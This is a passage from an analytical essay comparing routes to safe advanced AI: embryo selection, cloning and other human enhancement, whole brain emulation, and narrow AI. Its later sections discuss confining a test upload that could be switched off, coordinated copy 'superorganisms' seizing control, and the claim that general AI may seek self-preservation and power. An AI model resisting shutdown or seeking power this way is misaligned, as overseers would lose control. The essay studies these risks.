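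To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would need many donors at the start or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful genes. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raise them. In a passage in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this could reduce the method's appeal, but that a programme could spread its fixed costs over many children. Branwen estimated those costs at between $1 million and $100 million, so governments or large companies are more likely customers than individual couples.

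The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which scientists can already do in mice. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported that they had put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard about half of their chromosomes. About 9% of the resulting eggs developed into early embryos after fertilization, all with abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the technique would not provide the large supply of eggs that repeated selection needs. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Anomaly considers growing eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells a priority, because the small number of embryos in each IVF cycle limits what selection can do.

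Lab-grown eggs would be useful even without repeated selection. With 500 embryos to choose from and a score that explains 20% of the variance, the formula gives a gain of about 14 IQ points. An EA Forum post cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. If repeated selection became safe two years later and took five years in the laboratory, the first children would be born around 2041 and be old enough for advanced research in the 2060s. Ordinary embryo selection has no laboratory delay, but a child conceived in 2026 would not finish a doctorate before about 2052.

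Cloning would not require a polygenic score. A laboratory would put the DNA of a very intelligent person into an egg, and the child would be a much younger identical twin. Part of the donor's IQ came from luck and upbringing, so the clone would probably score lower. If genes account for 60% to 80% of the differences between people, the clones of someone with an IQ of 180 would average between 148 and 164. If John von Neumann's IQ was 180 and genes account for 70% of the differences, about 1,700 of the million clones in Wei Dai's outline would reach 180. The normal curve implies that only about 400 people alive today have an IQ that high. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory has cloned a human, and many countries forbid it.

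Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that descendants inherit the change. It could add variants that neither parent carries, and the gain would not depend on the number of embryos. But editors need to know which variants cause higher intelligence, whereas a score only needs variants that correlate with it. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit close to the real cause on a chromosome. Each edit would also add very little and could damage DNA elsewhere. If the average edit added a fifth of a point, for instance, a gain of 10 points would take fifty correct edits in one embryo.

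The only children known to have been born after embryo editing were born in China, and the editing targeted a gene connected with HIV infection. The announcement of their births in 2018 caused an outcry. In May 2025, three professional organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing that children would inherit. Later that year, the start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing as a way to prevent disease. Success in preventing a disease that comes from a single gene would still leave the much harder problem of raising intelligence.

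### Drugs and brain-machine interfaces

All the genetic methods so far require waiting for a child to grow up. Drugs and implants could in principle enhance people who are already researchers, but neither has come close to producing a large gain in intelligence.

Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil can help a tired or distracted person concentrate. In a trial published in 2023, forty healthy volunteers took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo before working on a puzzle that involved fitting the most valuable items into a limited space. On the drugs they worked harder, but the quality of their effort fell. A drug that helped researchers work longer hours might speed up their research, but it would not let them understand ideas they could not understand before.

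Brain-machine interfaces record or stimulate brain activity, usually through implanted electrodes. In 2023 a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of a motor neuron disease used one to communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in September 2025 that twelve people had received its device, which uses about a thousand electrodes to let paralysed people control computers. These devices greatly help patients by restoring a lost connection between the brain and the outside world, but a healthy researcher can already type and talk. To become more intelligent, that researcher would need a device that improves memory or reasoning, and nobody yet knows which signals such a device should send to which cells.

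### The two thresholds

Wei Dai's case for IA first is based on a guess that people need more intelligence to have a realistic chance of making a superintelligence safe than to build one of some kind. He thought that present humans are at best barely smart enough to build one, and that it would be surprising if both tasks required exactly the same intelligence.

Building a safe superintelligence takes at least as much intelligence as building any superintelligence, because a safe one is still a superintelligence. The size of the gap is unknown. Wei Dai had a strong intuition that it is large, partly because he thought building a safe one involved a lot of unsolved philosophy. Someone who expects safety to be a small addition to ordinary engineering will expect a small gap and see intelligence amplification as less urgent.

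If building a superintelligence takes much less intelligence than getting its goals right, the risk of an accident first rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. People far below the first level cannot build anything dangerous. Those between the two levels can build a superintelligence but will probably get its goals wrong, while those well above the second are likely to succeed or to notice that they are not ready. Wei Dai therefore wanted to delay major AI projects until enhanced children had grown up and could work on the problem.

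By the same reasoning, small enhancements could be dangerous, because they could make more people capable of building an unsafe superintelligence without making anyone capable of building a safe one. How much IA is enough then depends on how intelligent people must be to build a safe one, and the possible answers differ enormously.

Wei Dai gave the example of a safe AI that takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200 to build. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion has an IQ that high, so there may be none alive. Even if everyone's IQ rose by 10 points, only about eight people on Earth would reach 200, which is still too few. Tests cannot measure IQ this far from the average, and the curve may not hold there, but ordinary embryo selection would probably not produce enough such people. If an IQ of 160 is sufficient, the world already has about 260,000 such people, so it would make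 more sense to persuade some of them to work on safety than to breed others.

One reader argued for IA without assuming a sharp threshold of intelligence for building a Friendly AI. Even if ordinary people can build one, the outcome depends on how often a team that thinks it has succeeded is right. More intelligent builders might make fewer mistakes on the first attempt and be better at spotting a failure in time to stop it. Any real improvement in judgement would therefore be useful, provided that greater intelligence does improve judgement.

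### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser doubted in 2013 that raising human intelligence first would help build a Friendly AI. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out how to build one in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against people building the easier, unsafe kind. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140, because he knew too many brilliant people who supported AI goals he considered disastrous. He also cited psychological research by Keith Stanovich on how people can be intelligent without being rational.

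Several readers disagreed with him in part. One said that intelligence does not guarantee rationality, but that it is very hard to be rational without it. Another said that a pill raising everyone's IQ by 50 would not by itself make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would learn more from a good course in rational thinking. If these readers are right, IA would help most when combined with training, and anyone choosing researchers for a safety project should test their judgement as well as their IQ.

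Muehlhauser's second doubt concerned who would use the technology. IA would clearly favour safety if only safety researchers had it, but he thought a useful method would be very hard to keep secret. He could imagine an exception if the method also gave its users a 10% chance of cancer, because a few people devoted to building Friendly AI might accept that risk while most AI researchers would not. This exception only applies to methods that adults can choose for themselves, since imposing such a risk on a child would be much harder to justify.

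Another reader suggested that people interested in Friendly AI could adopt genetic enhancement early and raise their children to care about the subject. MIRI might offer it as an employee benefit. But children are free to choose other careers, and an enhanced child who grew up hearing about AI might decide to build one. Even if every child followed the plan, the parents' advantage would last only until other people began using the same technology.

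Muehlhauser gave most weight to his worry that widely available IA would accelerate research of every kind. Suppose that making a superintelligence safe takes $S$ years of work at today's pace and that building an unsafe one takes $U$ years. If IA multiplies the pace of safety research by $s$ and of other AI research by $u$, safety comes first when

$$\frac{S}{s} < \frac{U}{u}.$$

If making AI safe would take 60 years and building an unsafe AI would take 40, doubling the speed of both reduces these to 30 and 20, and the unsafe AI still comes first. Raising human intelligence changes the order only if it speeds up safety research more than work on unsafe AI, in this example by a factor more than 1.5 times as large. Equal acceleration could do harm, because governments and the public would have fewer years to understand the danger and agree on a response.

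IA could make a good outcome more or less likely. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a short announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's article, argued that iterated embryo selection might be the only form of IA apart from uploading with a large enough effect to matter. But MIRI could not tell whether the effect would be good. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but AGI research is easier to divide among many people than Friendly AI research, so having many more capable researchers could help AGI more. On the other side, Shulman suggested to Muehlhauser that IA might make the designers' understanding more important relative to computing power and trial and error, which should favour careful design. Muehlhauser agreed but doubted that the effect would be large enough to change the outcome.

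In 2013 he reluctantly leaned towards the view that worlds with slower economic and scientific growth have a better chance of building Friendly AI. Wei Dai's version of IA first avoids much of this objection because it includes a delay in AI development, which would give enhanced people time to work on safety before others could use their own enhanced abilities to build something dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether IA comes with a delay.

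### Yudkowsky's earlier and present views

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky challenged the common assumption that improving humans must be easier than building AI. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and it has no documentation. He compared enhancing it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747 and getting it to fly without killing it, when building the aeroplane from scratch might be easier. In 1993, Vinge had expected enhancing humans to be easier than building AI. Both can be right, since a working brain is a good starting point but may be very difficult to improve much further.

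The bird comparison is strongest against drugs, surgery and implants, which all have to improve an adult brain while it keeps working. It is weaker against embryo selection, because human brains already differ greatly in ability, and selection makes the better combinations of gene variants more common without anyone knowing how they work. Iterated selection falls in between, because it would use existing variants but push their combinations far outside the range that people have survived with.

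In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed that some method of enhancement might be easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to reduce the danger, and he wrote that he might change jobs if so. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and they hoped that people with augmented intelligence could eventually solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky most wants those people to be able to recognize when a plan will not work instead of talking themselves into it. Muehlhauser doubted that IQ would supply a similar skill.

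He could have been right about the bird and still hold his present view. Whether enhancement is slower than AI matters a great deal if AI development continues, but if a halt held, the slower method could still finish first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's technical governance team, says it could take decades of research before development can safely resume. That would be long enough for at least one generation of enhanced children to grow up. The agenda also says that a halt is not a complete strategy, because someone still has to solve the problem while it lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that augmented humans do this.

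However, the halt would have to come first, and present-day humans would have to maintain it. If it lasted only fifteen years, the children would still be at school when it ended. Starting enhancement early loses little time if the halt lasts, but some of the world's most capable young people may then be entering the job market when the restrictions fail.

### Whose values and whose children

Wei Dai thought IA would be safer even if it went wrong, because a disaster caused by enhanced humans would probably leave a future that human values had at least partly shaped. Whether this is true depends on the enhancement method. A couple who select among their ordinary embryos get a child they could have had anyway, so there is no special reason to expect the child's values to be inhuman. Even a clone of an existing genius would have the kind of mind that has already lived among other people.

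The company that tested its score on siblings also looked for side effects by comparing the scores of several thousand American children aged nine and ten with twenty psychological traits. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, caused somewhat less trouble, and did not have more autistic traits. This is reassuring about ordinary embryo selection, but the study did not measure how the children would use power as adults. It also compared people within the normal range, so it gives little information about someone whose score is eight standard deviations above average.

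Large changes to adults are harder to trust. One of Muehlhauser's readers considered an AI that has to make a person much smarter without changing anything else about them, and thought it would be easier to do this if the AI didn't have to preserve the person's goals. Checking that the goals had survived would require a precise account of human goals, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem that the enhanced person was supposed to solve. Small improvements, spaced so that friends and colleagues could notice changes in character, would reduce the danger but lose much of the speed that makes adult enhancement attractive.

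People can also keep their human values and still do great harm. Ambition and loyalty to one's own group are human, and an enhanced person would be better at acting on them. Vinge's fear of an elite is therefore partly about who gets the technology.

At present, embryo selection is available only to people who can pay for IVF and genetic testing. Branwen expected that if existing IVF patients could choose from hundreds of lab-grown embryos and selected them for intelligence, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. The benefits would also differ by ancestry, because researchers built the new company score using data from people of European descent. The score was 89% as strong among Hispanic Americans as among European Americans, 66% as strong among African Americans and 59% as strong among East Asian Americans, with wide uncertainty for the smaller groups. If the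 same ratios hold within families, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to about 4.8 for African American parents and 4.3 for East Asian American parents.

Public funding could make access more equal, and larger genetic studies of other populations would improve the scores. But making IA available to everyone would speed up research everywhere, which was Muehlhauser's main objection. Limiting it to a small group of safety researchers would avoid that, but would give them an advantage that nobody else had agreed to.

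The public may not want embryo selection for intelligence in any form. Surveys from 2004 to 2015, cited on the EA Forum, found that between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterwards. Ishii expects embryo selection to become more common because parents want desirable traits, but fears that children will suffer from false expectations and stigma. He recommends that policymakers consider prohibiting it, with a possible later exception for serious adult-onset diseases. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertising.

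## Copying human minds into computers first

An upload would start with the knowledge and character of the adult whose brain it copies, whereas an enhanced child takes about twenty-five years to become a researcher. People who knew that adult could judge whether the copy seemed like the same person. Engineers could also run the upload faster than the original brain, or start more copies when there was more work. These advantages help explain why many people who worried about AI around 2010 hoped that uploading would come first. But the technology depends on measurements that nobody has yet made in full for any animal.

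### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap in which engineers would scan a particular brain, translate the scan into a software model and run the model on a computer. To count as an emulation, the model has to reproduce the internal causes of the brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to reproduce the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

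Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which partly determines how strongly one neuron affects another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins.

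Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two gentler possibilities. Tiny devices might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until none of the original neurons were left, or a much better brain scanner might record everything from outside without damage. Neither technology exists. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even a superintelligence might not find a harmless method, because it would have to get petabytes of data out of a living brain. The memo's author used an AI model for many of the calculations.

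Translating the scan into a model is harder to plan for. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs numbers that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers get these by recording neurons in living animals and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300. The best worm recordings cover half of its neurons. In mice, researchers can record about a million of roughly 70 million neurons, but only at two readings a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals.

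Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain in this detail for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's behaviour follows from its shape, connections and chemistry, and to use this to interpret scans of larger brains. Nobody has shown that this works. Models also need rules for how connections change as the brain learns, which most current models leave out. A copy without these rules could hold a short conversation but would not remember it the next day.

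The last step is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, so that it has something to sense and act on. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain.

### Whether computers are fast enough

Nobody knows how much biological detail a working copy has to include, so the 2008 roadmap gave separate estimates for different levels of detail. The last two columns of the table show when Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power to run one human brain at normal speed. They based the earlier date on supercomputers and the later one on ordinary computers.

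| What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 50 | $10^{15}$ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Single neurons and their signals | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules inside the cells | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2044 | 2087 |
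| Proteins as well | $10^{7}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2048 | 2093 |
| The random behaviour of every molecule | $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ | 2111 | 2201 |

A billion-dollar project could bring the earlier dates forward by about 11 years, or the later ones by 19. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if simulating the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough, computers should be able to run a human brain before the middle of the century.

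The earlier dates were too optimistic. Running a model of single neurons at $10^{18}$ operations per second would take about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly \$25,000 each, the chips would cost \$375 million, years after the roadmap's faster trend had the price falling to \$1 million.

For a somewhat more detailed model, the 2026 memo estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Memory is the limit, because the chips have to hold three to five petabytes of data describing the synapses. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes 37,000 to 62,000 chips, so most of the memo's range is feasible only if engineers can compress the data. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives a figure of 20,000 chips for a simpler model on better hardware.

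A computer of that size already exists. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken around ten hours. The researchers did not have the data to copy a particular person's brain, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, identifies the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier for the field.

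### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, is the largest that researchers have fully mapped. The work took about five years. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the map to build a model and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. The group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

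Sceptics often point out that biologists have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans since 1986, yet the best model so far reproduces only simple movements and cannot learn. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record, because it twists as it crawls and its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. The model may therefore fail because recordings are missing, not because emulation is impossible. This is a fair reply, but the field still has no successful emulation.

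For mammals, the largest detailed maps cover about one cubic millimetre. A consortium called MICrONS published one from a mouse in 2025. Its members first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was awake, then scanned a piece of its visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The images take up more than a petabyte. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a scan at the same resolution would produce at least

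$$1.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{mm}^3 \times 1\ \frac{\text{petabyte}}{\text{mm}^3} = 1.2\ \text{zettabytes}.$$

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold, to roughly 10,000 to 20,000 petabytes. The finished model would be far smaller still, because it would only need to record the neurons and their connections.

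Time is a worse problem. The best electron microscopes capture 100 to 200 million points of tissue per second, and a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ points at a spacing of 10 nanometres. One microscope would need two to four months for the cubic millimetre and 190,000 to 380,000 years for a human brain. To finish in ten years, a project would have to run at least 19,000 microscopes without a break. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan for a mouse brain called for twenty microscopes running for five years, which scales up to a similar figure for a human brain, about 270,000 microscope-years.

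Expansion microscopy could be much faster. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes already work 56 times faster at a lower resolution, but nobody has yet combined that speed with the finer tissue preparation. If engineers could do so, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. The memo estimates that their parts would cost one to two billion dollars.

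People then have to check and correct the map. For a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex published in 2024, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron and had finished only 104 of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces the human work about eightyfold, but that would still require nearly two million people for a year. Many experts expect software to do nearly all of this work soon, and better AI would help this part of the process more than any other.

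Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he hopes for a mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years too early. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A copy of a particular person would take longer.

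That matters a great deal for AI safety, because the plan depends on copying particular people whom others trust. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and its funding is tiny next to what companies spend on AI. The memo concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first. It estimates that even with help from superintelligent AI, a human upload would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because tissue needs time to grow, react with chemicals and pass under microscopes. A long halt to AI development could let uploads arrive before AGI, as it could for enhanced children.

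### Whether an upload is an AGI

An upload of a person would run on a machine and be able to learn and reason across the same range of tasks as that person. By many definitions it would be an AGI, but not if an AGI has to be a designed machine. Evolution, upbringing and experience would have determined what the upload wants and how it thinks before the scan. Engineers would only have to copy the result accurately, which they could do without understanding it. In their roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom make the central assumption that someone could know every part of a brain and how each part responds to its neighbours without knowing why the whole is intelligent.

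Uploading avoids AGI in the sense that nobody has to write down human values or train a machine to have them. But an upload is still software, so its operators can copy it, speed it up or alter it, and someone else could steal it. People who fear AGI because it might have the wrong values therefore have much more reason to prefer uploads than people who fear any mind that can multiply in a data centre.

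The line also blurs if the copying is imperfect. Suppose engineers combine scans of fifty brains, fill the gaps with averages and adjust the model until it programs well. The result is not a copy of any one person, and its makers have chosen some of what it is good at and perhaps some of what it wants. The more they adjust it, the more it resembles neuromorphic AI. The generic emulation that Schons expects would fall somewhere between a faithful copy and neuromorphic AI.

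Another doubt is whether the copy would be a conscious person. Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain one neuron at a time with parts that work exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout. If consciousness vanished at a single replacement, it would have depended on one tiny part, which seems unlikely. If it faded slowly, there would be people with only half their experience left who sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious will reject this conclusion, and no instrument can settle the disagreement.

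Even if the copy is conscious, it may not be the same person. Chalmers imagines that a harmless scan of a man called Dave produces a digital Dave while the original goes home. Most people would say the one who went home is Dave and the other is a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave. One possible answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the digital Dave would be Dave only if the original were gone. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive a destructive upload, but would hesitate before trying it.

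An upload could do safety research whether or not the original person survived the process, so the plan to upload researchers first does not depend on the question of survival. That question does matter for a future in which everyone uploads. Consciousness matters there too, because if uploads are not conscious, a world containing only uploads would have no one for whom things could go well.

### What a few trusted copies could do

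The main argument for uploading first is that a copied mind would keep human values. A designed AI could have almost any goals, and its behaviour in tests might not show what it would do with more power, whereas a person's colleagues have decades of behaviour to judge by. Developers can also make a designed AI more capable while neglecting its values. This may be harder with uploading, because a brain copy that works well at all probably has most of its original's values.

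Speed is the other attraction. If a hundred uploaded researchers ran at a hundred times normal speed, each would do a century of work in a year, and together they would complete 10,000 years of research. This could be ideal for a problem that needs long thought and few experiments, which is how many people saw Friendly AI in 2011. The extra speed would help less with work that depends on training and testing large AI systems, because the uploads would spend much of their time waiting for results.

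At 20,000 chips per upload, the team would need 200 million chips if the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. One per cent of those would run about twenty uploads, the size of a small research group, at ordinary human speed.

But uploads won't arrive in 2026. The slowest rate of improvement that Sandberg and Bostrom used was a tenfold gain in computing per dollar every 6.4 years. At that rate, the money that buys 20,000 chips today would buy about 2,700 times as much computing in 2048. One upload would then cost as much to run as about seven chips do now, and the fast team would be affordable.

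Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that uploading is probably safer if it comes while computers are still slow, because its effects would then be gradual. If scanning and modelling take until 2050, the first successful copy could be followed within weeks by thousands of fast successors. Data is now a greater obstacle than hardware, so the world seems to be heading for a sudden change.

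Muehlhauser's objection to enhancement also applies to uploads, because they would be faster researchers. If uploads are widely available, some will speed up work on unsafe AI. The developers of uploading would have more control than the parents of enhanced children, because they could choose whom to copy first and what the copies worked on. They would lose that control once someone else built a scanner or stole a copy.

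### Building a brain-like AI by accident

In a 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon discussed the worry that uploading research could lead to neuromorphic (brain-like) AI before it leads to uploads. Engineers need an accurate scan of a person and a way to turn it into a working model to copy that person, but they might only need to know how the cortex learns to build a brain-like AI. They could then skip the scan, train the system on whatever data they liked, and end up with a powerful mind that didn't have the values of any actual person.

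Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuromorphic engineering among the benefits of partial success, so the people who wanted to advance uploading expected the spillover too. They also explained that it might be avoided if engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, because they may then finish an upload before anyone knows enough to build a brain-like AI. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be many different uploads from the start and no one of them would dominate.

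Zanichelli and colleagues recommend the opposite order, in which researchers would first discover how structure produces function in flies and fish, and only later scan a human. The rules that govern learning are among the most important things they would need to find, and AI companies would be interested in a rule that let machines learn from as few examples as an animal does. However, someone who knew how one synapse changes would still be far from knowing how to arrange billions of them into a mind.

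The danger that uploading research will speed up AGI is probably smaller now than it was in 2012. General-purpose AI has come from training very large networks on text and other data, with little help from recent neuroscience, so brain research would speed it up only if companies found that research more useful than their current methods. The memo estimates that spending \$100 million on uploading before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. If that rough figure is close to right, spillover is a weak reason to oppose uploading research today. The low figure also reflects how far uploading is behind AI. The objection would become strong again during a long halt to AI development, when a discovery about the brain could give someone a new way around the ban.

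### Faulty copies and altered ones

A copied mind could pass every short test and still be inaccurate. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment brain function can survive some damage. Long-term learning seems more delicate. Lack of sleep disrupts memory, common antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, and a small variation in one enzyme affects how people think. The memo suggests that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules might at first seem like the same person and then drift, much as someone might after years on a drug. It could also enter states that no living brain reaches.

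In 2012, Wei Dai proposed a cautious way to test an upload. Operators would isolate it from the outside world, prevent it from editing its own brain and run it no faster than a biological brain. If it turned out badly, they could switch it off, improve the scanning and try again. He asked whether he had overlooked any danger in this plan.

The precautions would make a sudden escape unlikely, because an isolated human mind running at human speed is not a superintelligence. But at that speed, a fault that takes ten years to appear would take ten years to find, and other developers might not wait that long. The operators would also have created what may be a person, with a claim not to be shut away or switched off. And while the first upload was safely confined, someone else could still use the same research to build neuromorphic AI.

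Some uploads would eventually want to become more intelligent. A LessWrong commenter argued that it is very hard to raise an upload's intelligence step by step without also changing what it wants, and that doing so safely requires much of the theory needed for Friendly AI. Another commenter expected the brain's tangled structure to slow down any attempt at rapid improvement. Both may be right, and slow improvement would give uploads time to be careful. They could change one copy slightly and let an unaltered copy decide whether to keep the change. However, many small changes, each acceptable to the version before it, could still add up to a mind that the original would have rejected.

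Some critics worried most about accurate copies, because people often abuse power, and a kind scientist might behave differently after discovering that she could outthink every government. One reply on LessWrong was to upload about a thousand people from different professions, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest. This depends on the thousand staying roughly equal, because if one upload makes more copies of itself or improves faster, the others may soon be unable to restrain it.

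### Copies that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that economic pressures favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole. An employer would save money by copying an upload for a task and deleting the copy afterwards. Most people would resist deletion, so the most profitable uploads would be those who did not mind it because they cared more about their group of copies than about themselves.

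A superorganism could be extremely well coordinated. Human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks, wants a larger share or has second thoughts. Copies recently made from one loyal person would have nearly the same goals and memories, and the group could replace any member that started to drift with a fresh copy from the archive. A general planning a coup could use these copies instead of having to persuade officers. Shulman thought this increased the risk of a group overriding everyone else's values.

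He also thought superorganisms could help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. One that gained control of the world could slow AI development and spend an enormous amount of subjective time making AI safe, or it could serve as an AI nanny that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI. Whether this would turn out well depends almost entirely on who was copied, and the rest of humanity might have no say in that.

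Hardware limits the threat at first. All 40 million H100-equivalents in the forecast could together run only about 2,000 uploads at normal speed, too few to replace an army or a civil service. By the time uploading is likely to work, the same money would buy enough hardware to run millions.

### Competition among uploads

If nobody takes control, uploads will compete. The economist Robin Hanson describes the likely result most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016). Once a business can copy a good worker whenever it needs another, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running the copy. At an assumed rent of \$2 per chip-hour, an upload on today's hardware would cost \$40,000 an hour, too expensive for work such as accounting. With the computing improvements projected for 2048, it would cost about \$15 an hour. Biological humans could not earn enough to live on and would have to rely on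 investments or charity. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and to spend most of their time working.

Competition could also change what uploads are like. Suppose two families of copies start out the same size, but one gives up friendship and music and therefore grows 10% faster each year. After fifty years it outnumbers the other by more than a hundred to one. This could happen even if nobody wanted it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that this process could eventually remove everything that makes life worth living, perhaps even consciousness, if unconscious software did the same work more efficiently.

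Hanson is less gloomy. He expects uploads to keep much of human nature, because their brains would be hard to redesign, and to find their lives worth living, as many poor and hard-working people have in the past. He may be right about the first generations, but his argument weakens as uploads learn to alter themselves. They might also build a designed AI that outcompetes them. Humanity would then face a second dangerous transition after surviving the transition to uploads.

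Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably stop this kind of evolution, by preventing uploads that abandon what people value from multiplying. But a power able to enforce that rule on every computer in the world is much like the superorganism that Shulman warned about. Laws that limit copying and guarantee uploads some free time might be enough if governments can see who is running what. Eckersley and Sandberg thought much would depend on computer security. If owners can keep control of their machines, uploads have to pay for their computing and obey the law like anyone else. But if computing power is easy to steal, the most ruthless copies can multiply on other people's hardware, and contracts and censuses would not stop them.

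## Getting the benefits from narrow AI alone

Enhancing humans and copying brains would both take decades, whereas narrow AI already exists. Single-purpose programs predict protein shapes, forecast the weather and beat every human at chess. Some people therefore think that humanity can get nearly everything it wants from AGI by building more systems like these and leaving the important decisions to humans. Part of the appeal is that no single system would be much smarter than a person overall, so there might never be a singularity.

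### Three versions of the claim

The German novelist Karl von Wendt argued in 2023 for building narrow AI instead of AGI, because he believed that nobody could control a self-improving AGI and that proving one safe might be impossible. He pointed out that single-purpose machines such as cars, aeroplanes and washing machines would together look like magic to someone from the 17th century, and he saw no sign that specialized technology was near its limit. He expected specialized AI and the people using it to cure most diseases, automate factories and perhaps settle space. He admitted that even a large network of narrow systems could not match an aligned superintelligence and might cost more to build, but the alternative he had in mind was an AGI that nobody knows how to align.

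Von Wendt argued that narrow systems are safer because they do not need a model of the world that includes themselves. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, can work without one, so it has no way to infer that someone might switch it off or that it should prevent this. He thought self-preservation and power-seeking come with general intelligence, and that a narrow system would pursue them only if someone deliberately trained it to, as an army might.

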